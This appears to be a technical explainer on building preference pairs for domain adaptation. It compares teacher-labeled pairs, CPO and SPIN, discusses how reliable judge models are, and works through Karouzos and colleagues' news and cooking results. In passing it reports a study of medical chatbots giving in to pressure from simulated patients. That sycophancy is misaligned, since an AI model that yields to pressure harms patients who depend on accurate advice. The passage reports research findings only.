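Two replies form a pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.1. Suppose the human tutor's reply has $y = 0.7$ and $r = 0.6$, for a score of 0.65, and GPT-4o's has $y = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, for a score of 0.70. The difference is too small, so they don't form a pair. If the smallest model's reply scores 0.45, each of the other two forms a pair with it and is the chosen answer in that pair. Four replies can form six pairs. The researchers got 9,662 training pairs from about 3,080 points in the conversations, so the threshold removed roughly half of the possible pairs.

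Under this method, a human reply can score higher than GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the human tutors' replies were often better at getting a correct answer from the pupil, because they were short. On that measure, always rejecting the human reply would have mislabeled many pairs. However, the scoring used a model's predictions of pupils' answers instead of real pupils, and GPT-4o rated all the replies, including its own.

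For the Japanese and English models in the LLM-jp-4 family, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, built preference pairs without any answers from a teacher. After SFT, each model wrote four answers to every prompt. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, provided that the pair met three conditions:

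- The chosen answer scored above 6.
- The two scores differed by at least 2 points.
- The longer answer was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter one, in tokens.

Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 5 produce a pair if the lengths are close enough. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 produce none, because the answers are too similar in quality. Scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1 also produce none, because even the best answer is poor. For safety prompts, the scale ran from 1 to 5, and the chosen answer needed a score above 3 and a lead of at least 1 point. Each model needed its own dataset because the pairs consisted of its own answers. The final dataset had 154,561 pairs for the model with 8 billion parameters and 144,131 for the one with 32 billion.

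The filter limits length because judges can favor longer answers, and a student trained on their choices may then learn to write at length. In the cruise ship example, counting words instead of tokens, the highlights have 23 words, summary A has 34, B has 46 and C has 22. The filter would remove B, which is accurate but long, and keep C, which is false. Across CNN/DailyMail, a reference of average length could pair only with teacher summaries of about 37 to 84 tokens. A length filter helps against length bias, but only a judge that checks the summary against the article could catch the mistake in C.

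### What to use as the rejected answer

The reference response is the easiest choice because the dataset already contains it, but it differs from the teacher's writing in some ways unrelated to quality. In the example on Hugging Face's page, each highlight has a space before its final period. Unless the developer cleans the text first, a reward model could learn to distinguish chosen from rejected answers by this space alone.

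Using a weaker model's answer as the rejected one avoids some of this problem, particularly if both models come from the same family, as in Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. The developer has to generate a second set of answers, but a small model can do this with little compute. The developer can also adjust the quality gap by choosing a weaker or stronger model for the rejected answers.

The student's own answers are another option. They contain the mistakes the student makes, so training can target those mistakes. A developer adapting a model to news could have it summarize each article before training and pair that summary with the teacher's. In LLM-jp-4, both answers come from the student. This removes differences in style between two models, but the chosen answer is never better than the best of the student's four attempts.

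Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, made the rejected answer worse by design. They had a model answer an instruction, then write a slightly different instruction and a good answer to that one. The second answer became the rejected answer to the original instruction. For news, the rejected answer would be a well-written summary of a slightly different story. The label is fairly reliable because the rejected answer addresses the wrong instruction. The two answers are also similar in style because the same model writes both. But Wang and colleagues were training a judge, which has to detect answers that don't address the instruction. A student summarizer trained only on such pairs would learn to stay on topic but would learn little about, say, how long a summary should be.

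The number of pairs per prompt also matters. Karouzos and colleagues build three pairs from each article, all with the same rejected answer, the reference highlights. If the highlights are better than the teacher's three answers, all three labels are wrong. LLM-jp-4 usually uses one pair per prompt, or two when several answers tie for the lowest score. A developer with a judge could similarly keep only the best of the teacher's three answers, and only if it scores higher than the highlights.

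### Cost and licenses

The cost of the news dataset depends mainly on how much text the teacher reads and writes. The articles average about 760 tokens, so reading each one once would take 218 million tokens. Writing 861,339 summaries at the full 512 tokens would add 441 million. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the total would be about $660, or about $300 if the summaries were 100 tokens long. Collecting one human preference for each article would cost about $192,000 at the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated.

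A judge that scored the reference and all three teacher summaries together would read about 320 million tokens, adding about $320 at the same assumed price. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to skip the judge, at least for a dataset of this size.

A developer may also need far fewer pairs. When Karouzos and colleagues trained on a tenth of the news data, DPO's win rate on news fell only from 78.50% to 77.08%, and the win rates for SFT, KTO and ORPO rose slightly.

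License terms can rule out a teacher model. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms restrict training competing models without its approval. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 licenses allow training on outputs, but they set rules for naming any resulting model that is released and add conditions for companies with more than a certain number of users. Karouzos and colleagues used a teacher covered by the Llama 3.3 license, so a developer who copies their setup should check that license for similar conditions before releasing a student model.

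These restrictions can also affect a developer who uses someone else's data. Liu and colleagues wanted to use FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, but its makers had used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 450,000 sample pages and trained a filter on the ratings. To avoid the Llama terms, Liu and colleagues had an openly licensed model, Qwen3-32B, rate the same pages. They then trained a new filter and ran it over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 high-end processors about a day and a half. They also chose gpt-oss-120b as their judge because, although it comes from OpenAI, it has an open-source license.

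The prompts are also licensed. CNN/DailyMail and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the source of the cooking questions, permit commercial use, but PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the safety prompts, does not.

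## When is the teacher's answer better than the reference?

Labeling by source gives correct labels only where the teacher's answer is better than the reference. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by showing a sample of pairs to GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that they also use to score their trained students. It preferred the teacher's answer in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. They report a sample size of 200, which must mean 200 pairs from each domain, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs (193 and 195) only at that size. A sample that large puts the news figure within about three percentage points of the judge's rate across the whole dataset. An error rate of 3.5% would still mean about 30,000 wrong labels among the 861,339 news pairs.

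These figures are based on one model's judgments. Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge with human volunteers on 60 pairs of cooking answers. It agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time, while the volunteers agreed with one another 77% of the time. The volunteers didn't need to know anything about cooking, though, and the answers they compared came from student models, not the teacher. The researchers didn't compare the judge with people on news. Under its standard prompts, the judge picks the news summary that better covers the important points or the more helpful cooking answer, with no instruction to check facts. It could easily miss a fluent mistake, such as the invented cause of death in the cruise ship example.

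Karouzos and colleagues don't report checking whether the teacher's answers in the safety pairs are better than the references. Some of those references may already be sensible refusals, and the teacher's refusals may be no better.

A win rate of 96.5% could mean that the teacher is strong or that the references are weak. In news and cooking, there is good reason to suspect weak references.

### Why the references may be weak

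The highlights in CNN/DailyMail are bullet points that the two news sites published with their articles. Researchers used them as summaries because they were available in bulk. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate the highlights for 100 articles alongside summaries by language models. Three workers marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings for the highlights and for three of the models, each prompted with a one-line instruction. The sizes of the instruction-tuned models are estimates.

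| Summary by | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset (highlights) | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, no instruction tuning | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, instruction-tuned | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |

On these averages, labeling by source would have worked with the smallest teacher but failed with one 500 times its size, because the larger model hadn't learned to follow instructions and often wrote irrelevant text. Karouzos and colleagues' teacher is instruction-tuned and newer than any of these models, so its answers probably beat the highlights easily.

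Zhang and colleagues also paid six freelance writers $4 an article to write summaries of about 50 words. Annotators compared 100 of these with the best model's summaries and preferred each about equally often. So the highlights are weak, but human-written summaries in general are not. A teacher of that quality would have won only about half the time against a developer's references if they had been written by people trying to write good summaries.

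Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, took 100 new CNN articles and asked three people per article to pick the best and worst of three summaries. The summaries came from an instruction-tuned GPT-3 given a simple prompt; BRIO, a model trained to imitate the CNN/DailyMail highlights; and T0, a model trained on many tasks. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best on 58% of the articles, BRIO's on 36% and T0's on 8%, counting ties. People therefore liked GPT-3's summaries more than those of a model trained to write like the highlights, but this is only indirect evidence about the highlights themselves, which weren't compared. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3's summary on fewer than 30% of the articles. The 96.5% from a single judge model can't show how divided readers would be, because the judge gives only one verdict per pair.

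References can also be weak because of how the dataset was built. XSum, a collection of BBC articles, uses each article's opening sentence as the reference and removes it from the text. Zhang and colleagues' crowdworkers rated only 37% of these references faithful, presumably because facts in the opening sentence often appear nowhere else in the article. Such a reference may be true, but a student trained to imitate it would learn to add facts that aren't in the text it is given.

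A forum reply can also be a poor reference because it doesn't answer the question. In one of Karouzos and colleagues' cooking examples, a user asks why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would do instead. The reference is a single sentence from someone who likes to put potatoes there to catch the fat. That is a friendly contribution to a thread where others can answer, but on its own it answers neither part of the question. Almost any teacher's answer that addresses the question will look better.

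### Letting either answer win

In machine translation, we can test what happens when the references are better. The references in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) were human translations from FLORES-200, a dataset with a reputation for quality, but even these have flaws. One Chinese sentence says that Martelly, a Haitian politician, is on his fifth provisional electoral council in four years. The reference calls it his "fifth CEP" without explaining the abbreviation, while GPT-4 spelled the name out.

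Xu and colleagues took about 2,000 sentences in ten translation directions and collected three translations of each: the reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated each translation against the original sentence, not against the reference. The researchers used the translation with the highest average score as the chosen answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer, and dropped the third. For example, if the reference scores 90, GPT-4 scores 86 and ALMA scores 82, the reference is chosen and ALMA's translation is rejected. ALMA's translation can also be chosen over the reference, if it scores highest and the reference scores lowest.

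The scores show how often a label by source would have been right:

| Translation by | Direction | Beats the reference, by KIWI-XXL | Beats the reference, by XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Into English | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | Out of English | 49% | 38% |
| ALMA | Into English | 73% | 60% |
| ALMA | Out of English | 42% | 35% |

Even with the same teacher and dataset, the answer that should be labeled as chosen can depend on the direction of translation. If a developer had always chosen GPT-4's translation, most labels would have been right for translations into English. For translations out of English, more than half would have been wrong or no better than a tie according to either scorer, probably because language models learn from far more English than Czech or Icelandic.

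Averages can hide how often the reference is better. For translation into English, GPT-4's mean XCOMET score was 94.7 and the references' was 88.8, but GPT-4 won only 54% of the comparisons. This suggests that a minority of the references were very poor and many of the rest were about as good as GPT-4's translations or better.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is also the name of the loss that Xu and colleagues trained with. It removes the starting model from the DPO loss and adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

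$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

For translation out of English, CPO on these pairs raised ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score from 82.7 to 85.7, above both GPT-4 (83.8) and the references (83.5). But ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered it slightly, to 82.1, so well-chosen labels were not enough. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones that had words deleted or swapped at random, CPO reached only 83.1. The model evidently learned more when the rejected translation was good but imperfect than when it was obviously broken.

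Because the same scorers picked the training labels and graded the results, the model might simply have learned to produce whatever they score highly. Xu and colleagues therefore had four bilingual speakers rate English translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 before training to 5.16 after, which is evidence that the scorers were measuring real improvement, at least for Chinese into English. Translation has scoring models that follow human ratings closely, but a developer entering a new domain would usually have to rely on a general-purpose judge.

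### Preferring the dataset's answer

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite rule. Its method, SPIN, always treats the dataset's answer as chosen and the student's own attempt at the same prompt as rejected. The student trains on these pairs with a loss that closely resembles DPO's, then writes new attempts, which become the rejected answers for the next round.

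In one example, the prompt is a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's answer cites a lack of current data and suggests buses. The student's first attempt gives precise, apparently invented percentages for cars, bikes and walking. After one round of training, the student describes the options without the numbers.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training converges only when the student's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. At that point, chosen and rejected answers are indistinguishable, so the student can match the dataset but training doesn't push it any further, a limit they acknowledge. The teacher method removes this limit by training the student to move away from the reference, and the new limit is near the teacher's quality.

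| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher method | The teacher's | The reference | The teacher's answer beats the reference |
| SPIN | The dataset's | The student's own | The dataset's answer beats the student's |
| CPO | The highest-scoring | The lowest-scoring | The scorers rank the answers correctly |

The first two conditions can both hold if the reference is better than the student's answer but worse than the teacher's. This seems to be true for news. According to Karouzos and colleagues' judge, the untuned Llama student beat the highlights only 16% of the time, so SPIN's labels would have been mostly right at the start. On cooking questions, the same untuned student beat the forum replies 61% of the time, so SPIN would have trained it toward replies that the judge usually rated worse than the student's own.

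In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. They describe the method as getting more out of human data, but their prompts and answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its makers had generated with OpenAI's models. The chosen answers therefore came from a stronger model and the rejected ones from a weaker model, much as in orca_dpo_pairs. The result provides little evidence about whether a person's answer should be chosen over a model's.

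### When the reference holds knowledge the teacher lacks

The highlights and the potato tip are weak because nobody wrote them as careful answers. In medicine or law, a specialist may have written the reference, and it may contain information the teacher lacks. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of two medical answers, one based on the current World Health Organization guidelines and the other on the 2020 version. A judge trained before the update may prefer the outdated answer. A teacher with the same gap would write the outdated answer, and labeling by source would mark the doctor's up-to-date one as rejected.

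*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives an example of this from law. Three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a judgment. GPT-4.1 scored 37 points out of 100 on that task, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. Their judgments cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist. Current models would probably do better. But a developer who had used one of these three as a teacher, with real judgments as references, would have trained the student to prefer judgments with these errors to real ones.

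A model judge might not have caught the problem, since another model's grades for the exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. *BriefMe* (2025) reports a better result for a model judge on American legal briefs. One author with a relevant background reviewed how experts and a model had rated argument summaries, and gave the model's ratings an average of 4.6 out of 5, compared with averages of 2.4 to 4.2 for the experts. This is only one person's view, but it shows that expert ratings aren't necessarily better.

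Medicine has much more evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies that compared LLM judges with experts, with a range from 66% to 96%. This is similar to an earlier finding, cited in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of general chatbot comparisons. The type of task explains much of the range in the medical results. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work, such as checking whether a record contains a given item, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly more than that, at 0.57 to 0.73, so part of the shortfall comes from questions on which experts differ.

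The question is still open for stronger models. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared leading models with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one task, Claude scored 82%, above the physicians' own agreement rate of 77%, but no general-purpose model matched physicians on all five. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and model judges compared the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions. They generally agreed on which AI tool was best but not on how the others ranked. The model judges' results were also more lopsided than the specialists', which is a reason to be careful with a figure like 96.5%.

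Softer subjects aren't always harder to judge. For emotional support, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found substantial agreement between judges and clinically trained raters, with kappa between 0.63 and 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters were scoring three defined qualities, such as whether a reply soothes the user, and a clear definition probably helps a model as much as it helps a person.

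A community's conventions are harder to define from outside. Karouzos and colleagues wrote a second prompt for their cooking judge, asking it to favor a "professional culinary persona" and ordinary kitchen terms over engineering jargon. This is a sensible guess at what the forum values, but the reply about potatoes reads like a home cook chatting, and the forum's members may prefer that to a professional tone.

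### Random errors and systematic errors

How much the wrong labels matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and a careless labeler reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers say. The data will then show A winning with probability

$$\tilde{p} = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1, but A still scores higher. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, random errors never reverse the order, and with more pairs the average label converges on the correct preference. This helps explain how Lee and colleagues' student could learn from a small labeler that was often wrong.

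Systematic errors depend on the content of the pair. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cooking questions, 30 are about preserving food at home. The teacher gives the better answer to all the others, but its advice on preserving is out of date, and the forum's reply is safer in 25 of the 30 cases. Overall, 97.5% of the labels are correct, the same figure as in the cooking check. But because 83% of the labels on preserving food are wrong, the student learns to prefer the outdated advice. Ten times as many questions would produce ten times as many wrong labels about preserving food.

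Labeling answers by source also favors the teacher's stylistic habits, whether or not readers like them. For example, about 10% of the teacher's news summaries open with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the highlights. In CPO's data the reference sometimes wins, so the labels don't always favor one writer's habits.

Judges make systematic errors too, and high overall agreement can hide them. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether medical chatbots give in to pressure from simulated patients. A panel of three model judges agreed almost perfectly with each of two physicians on whether a chatbot had given in, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. The physicians put 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations in a separate category for chatbots that avoided the issue, but the panel never used that category.

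Adding judges averages out their random differences but leaves any error they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools* combined several judges into a jury, whose rankings had practically no correlation with the specialists' (−0.067).

*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a medical judge against physicians separately on each criterion, because agreement about completeness doesn't guarantee agreement about safety. Agreement on one subject within a domain doesn't guarantee agreement on another either. A random sample of 200 cooking pairs would contain about six questions on preserving food, and a judge whose knowledge was as out of date as the teacher's would approve all six. To find the error, a developer would need someone who knows food preservation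 to read a larger sample of pairs only on that subject.

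## How well does it work in the target domain?

Karouzos and colleagues trained each of two student models in more than two dozen ways and tested them in both the source and the target domain. On news, the best student trained on the teacher's answers beat the reference highlights 83.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the best student trained without them. The benefit was smaller on cooking questions, where one of the two students gained almost nothing.

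### The students and their training

The three shifts differ in how far apart the domains are. In the first, the source domain has about 92,000 preference pairs for summaries of Reddit posts, and the target domain is news. The articles average 760 tokens and the posts 310, and a news summary needs a more formal tone. In the second, the source domain has 57,000 preference pairs for answers to engineering questions, and the target domain is cooking questions. Both sets of questions come from Reddit forums and have similar lengths (155 and 120 tokens), so the topic changes much more than the form. In the third, the source domain has 12,300 pairs about cybercrime, and the target domain has 6,800 requests involving violence or physical harm. Requests in both domains are short, at around 25 tokens.

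The cooking and violence datasets contain human preferences, but the experiment treats those domains as unlabeled. The main results don't include a student trained on the withheld preferences, so they don't show how close the teacher's pairs come to human ones.

Both students, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, are base models, which have had only their initial training on raw text. They have not learned to follow instructions, so they may continue an article instead of summarizing it. Part of what they gain from any training is therefore learning what the task is. The researchers included OLMo because its developers publish all of its training data, which lets others check for leaked test data. The researchers trained both students with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

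Training has up to two stages, SFT and then one of the five preference methods (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO or GRPO). For the news shift, the settings are:

- Source only: SFT on Reddit summaries, then preference training on Reddit pairs.
- Direct: no SFT, only preference training on Reddit pairs. This applies to DPO, KTO and ORPO.
- Mixed: SFT on Reddit summaries and news highlights together, then preference training on Reddit pairs.
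- Target SFT: SFT on news highlights, then preference training on Reddit pairs.
- Teacher: SFT on the teacher's news summaries, then preference training on the teacher's news pairs.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested each student after SFT alone. Only the teacher setting uses preferences about news, while the mixed and target settings show what a developer can get from the highlights without a teacher.

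### What a win rate of 50% means

For each test prompt, GPT-5 nano sees the student's answer and the reference in random order and picks the better one. If it prefers the student's answer $N_w$ times and the reference $N_l$ times, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{N_w}{N_w + N_l} \times 100$$

A student that imitated the reference writers perfectly would score about 50%, because the judge would have no consistent reason to prefer either answer. Llama scored 54.90% on news after SFT on the reference highlights, so it learned roughly what it could from them. To score far above 50%, a student needs to learn from something better than the references. The teacher's own summaries won 96.5% of the comparisons in the check on the training pairs, so imitating the teacher could in principle give a student a much higher score.

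A student can score above 50% without a teacher if it already did so before training. The untuned Llama won 61.37% of comparisons on cooking questions, and SFT on forum replies raised this to 64.94% rather than lowering it toward 50%. The light training probably preserved much of the model's earlier ability. The test was also fairly demanding, since the reference answer to each question was the reply that people had preferred out of two.

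Differences between win rates are hard to compare because each point is harder to gain near 100% than near 50%. The Bradley-Terry model offers a more even scale. If an answer wins with probability $w$, its score exceeds the reference's by

$$d = \log \frac{w}{1 - w}$$

Going from 50% to 60% requires a rise of 0.4 in $d$, while going from 89% to 99% requires 2.5. The scale can also be used to estimate how two students would fare against each other. If their advantages over the same references are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the first should win with probability $\sigma(d_1 - d_2)$. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that all prompts are alike.

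### Results on news and cooking

The table gives each student's win rate in the target domain. In each cell, the left score is from training on source-domain data alone, and the right score is from the teacher setting.

| Method | Llama, news | OLMo, news | Llama, cooking | OLMo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.96 | 39.14 | 61.37 | 57.34 |
| SFT only | 36.07 → 83.37 | 39.04 → 70.54 | 60.08 → 76.04 | 64.35 → 66.74 |
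| SFT, then DPO | 58.09 → 78.50 | 41.70 → 72.26 | 61.45 → 75.52 | 57.53 → 65.27 |
| SFT, then KTO | 51.10 → 83.01 | 39.64 → 70.16 | 58.95 → 75.38 | 58.55 → 66.04 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 35.30 → 82.38 | 54.00 → 71.45 | 58.34 → 76.15 | 48.08 → 65.82 |
| SFT, then PPO | 59.69 → 61.42 | 41.70 → 60.92 | 58.05 → 72.45 | 58.15 → 68.50 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.78 → 80.19 | 42.80 → 68.89 | 62.00 → 62.39 | 58.30 → 65.10 |

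The teacher setting scores higher in all 24 comparisons, by 0.4 to 47 points. The choice of method also matters less with the teacher's data. On news, Llama's scores vary by 24 points across methods when it trains on Reddit data. With the teacher's data, five of the six methods score within 5 points of one another, and SFT alone does at least as well as DPO.

Only PPO falls outside that range. It started from the student that had reached 83.37% through SFT on the teacher's summaries, and it lowered the score to 61.42%. GRPO similarly lowered Llama's score on cooking from 76.04% to 62.39%. One possible cause is the reward model, which learned from pairs in which one answer was always the teacher's. It may have rewarded features that identify the teacher's writing but don't make an answer better. Karouzos and colleagues describe the PPO result as a failure across domains, but they give two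 scores for the same student on Reddit, 31.87% in their text and 71.87% in their table. The news score is the same in both places.

Summaries of a travel article about the Greek island of Kefalonia show the difference. The article's highlights praise the island's lack of crowds and recommend an outing to the harbor at Fiskardo. After source-only DPO, Llama wrote two sentences that called the island unspoilt and mentioned a stray cat named Arthur. After DPO in the teacher setting, it wrote about the low level of tourism, the author's villa, Arthur, a wildfire and the recommendation to visit Fiskardo. A judge looking for the most important points has good reason to prefer the second summary because it includes the main recommendation.

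The second summary is also much longer, at 100 words, compared with 35 for the source-only student's and 50 for the highlights. The win rates don't adjust for length, and when Lee and colleagues adjusted for it in their study of RLAIF, the students' lead on summaries shrank by more than half. But the judge's instructions here call for a concise summary without unimportant details, which should offset some of the advantage of writing more.

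### Comparing it with the best alternative

Source-only training is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the target references that the developer already has. It was especially weak for OLMo, which won 40.74% of comparisons on Reddit after source-only DPO, slightly less than the 41.78% it won before any training. Since OLMo hadn't improved even in the source domain, it had little improvement to carry over to news. When the SFT stage mixed Reddit summaries with news highlights, OLMo won 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news after the same preference training.

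It is fairer to compare the best score in the teacher setting with the best score from any other training. The last column shows how often the teacher-trained student would win a direct comparison, as estimated with the Bradley-Terry formula above.

| Student and domain | Best without the teacher | Best with the teacher | Difference | Estimated direct win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 68.50 (mixed SFT, then DPO) | 83.37 (SFT only) | 14.87 | 70% |
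| Llama, cooking | 66.29 (mixed SFT, then KTO) | 76.15 (SFT, then ORPO) | 9.86 | 62% |
| OLMo, news | 66.90 (mixed SFT, then DPO) | 72.26 (SFT, then DPO) | 5.36 | 56% |
| OLMo, cooking | 66.68 (target SFT only) | 68.50 (SFT, then PPO) | 1.82 | 52% |

By this measure, the method gives Llama a clear advantage and OLMo a modest one on news. In the last row, where OLMo's training stops after SFT, the teacher's cooking answers beat the forum replies as training data by only 66.74% to 66.68%. The researchers report one score for each setting, so a difference that small could easily reverse in another run. The comparison slightly favors the alternatives, because the best of 21 results is more likely to be a lucky one than the best of six.

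A developer who can't use a teacher, perhaps because of its license, may still close some of the gap by ordering the training stages well. Llama reached 56.82% on news after SFT on the highlights and then DPO on Reddit pairs. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit summaries between those two stages raised the score to 65.56%, close to the best result without a teacher.

The order of the two rounds of SFT mattered a lot. Training on the highlights first and Reddit second gave 56.40% on news, while the reverse order gave only 35.22%. This is odd, because the reverse order ends with news, and training on news alone gave 54.90%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training on news late damages the summarization skill the student gained on Reddit. But the student trained only on news never had that Reddit training and still scored almost 20 points higher, so this can't be the whole explanation.

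### Why the generalization gap can mislead

The researchers also report each student's generalization gap, which is its source-domain win rate minus its target-domain win rate. Llama's gap between Reddit and news was 31.78 points after source-only DPO and 17.29 after DPO in the teacher setting. A small gap can mean that a student transferred well or that it did badly in both domains. OLMo's gap after source-only DPO was −0.96, one of the smallest in the study, but it won only about 41% of comparisons in each domain.

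The gap also depends on how good the references are. In the teacher setting, Llama trained only on news, yet after SFT it won 95.70% of comparisons on Reddit and 83.37% on news. This 12-point gap probably exists because the Reddit posters' own summaries are easier to beat than the news highlights, since a lack of training on news can't explain it. Some of the other students' gaps probably have the same cause, and no amount of training on news would remove that part. For a developer who wants good news summaries, the win rate on news is more useful than the gap.

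### How much of the gain comes from the teacher?

The teacher setting makes two changes to source-only SFT. The student trains on news instead of Reddit posts, and it learns from a large model's summaries instead of people's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the method's effectiveness mainly to the first change, the relevance of the domain. Four of their scores make it possible to separate the two. Each is Llama's win rate on news after SFT alone:

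| Training prompts | References as answers | Teacher's answers | Gain from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 36.07 | 44.15 | 8.08 |
| News articles | 54.90 | 83.37 | 28.47 |
| Gain from the domain | 18.83 | 39.22 | |

The differences in the last row and column, and the analysis that follows, are calculations from the published scores and not findings of the study.

Moving to news articles adds 18.83 points by itself, and moving to the teacher's better summaries adds 8.08. Making both changes adds 47.30 points, which is 20.39 more than the sum of the separate gains, so each change makes the other more valuable.

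On the Bradley-Terry scale, switching to the teacher's answers raises the student's score by 0.34 points with Reddit posts and by 1.42 with news articles, about four times as much. The larger gain with news articles is therefore not merely a result of measuring in percentages.

The 50% benchmark explains part of the pattern. A student trained on news highlights sees the right kind of article, but it learns to write highlights, so its score stays close to 50%. Training on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts gives a student better writing to learn from, but the posts are short personal stories, so it gets no practice finding the main points in articles more than twice as long.

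The domain's share of the 47.30 points depends on which change is counted first. The domain accounts for 18.83 points (40%) if it changes first, and for the remaining 39.22 points (83%) if the teacher's answers come first. Averaging the two orders gives about 61% for the domain and 39% for the teacher, and the split is almost the same on the Bradley-Terry scale. This supports the claim that the domain matters more, but the teacher's share is too large to treat as secondary.

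The domain's effect is also easier to measure in the column for the teacher's answers, because the same model writes every summary, so the 39-point difference reflects the change from Reddit posts to news. In the references column, the writers change too, from Reddit users to news editors, so the 18.83-point difference combines the effect of the domain with any difference in how well the two groups write.

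Training on news also helped with Reddit posts. Llama reached 95.70% on Reddit after SFT on the teacher's news summaries, compared with 59.57% after SFT on Reddit summaries and 89.87% from source-only DPO, which used 92,000 human preferences about Reddit posts. Domain relevance can't explain this result, because news was the less relevant domain. A good summarizing style learned from a strong teacher evidently carried over from news to Reddit, although it carried over much less in the other direction. Length may be one reason, since a student that has learned to condense long articles can probably also handle short posts.

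Karouzos and colleagues made their claim about domain relevance partly to rule out the amount of data as an explanation. The news dataset is much larger than the Reddit one, so a student model might do better simply because it trains on more examples.

### How much data does it take?

To test this, the researchers trained Llama on one tenth of the teacher's news data, which is at most about 86,000 teacher summaries, slightly fewer than the number of Reddit pairs. Compared with training on the full set, the win rate on news rose from 83.37% to 83.68% for SFT, from 83.01% to 84.38% for KTO, and from 82.38% to 82.58% for ORPO, but fell by 1.4 points for DPO. These differences are small and go in both directions, which suggests that the other nine tenths of the data did not measurably improve results on news.

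The extra data may have helped a little outside the target domain. On Reddit posts, training on the smaller set lowered SFT's win rate from 95.70% to 92.75% and ORPO's from 96.80% to 92.26%, but hardly changed the win rates for DPO and KTO.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a small number of examples is enough to teach the student the style and values of CNN/DailyMail summaries. That style must be largely the teacher's, though, because the student imitates the teacher's summaries rather than the dataset's highlights. A single model following a single instruction writes consistently, so a student can probably learn its style from relatively few examples.

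At the price assumed earlier, generating a tenth of the dataset would cost at most about $66. A developer could then afford to check the labels much more carefully, for example by having a stronger model compare every teacher summary with the article. Collecting one human preference for each of 28,700 articles would cost about $19,000, a tenth of the earlier estimate for the whole dataset. It is unknown whether a student could learn as much from that many human preferences.

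The experiment tests nothing smaller than one tenth of the data, so it's unclear how much further a developer could reduce it. It also covers only Llama and news. A domain with more varied prompts, such as cooking, might need more examples. Any sample of articles can teach a student model a general way of summarizing, but it can't learn how to preserve fruit from answers about roasting meat.

### Why cooking gained less

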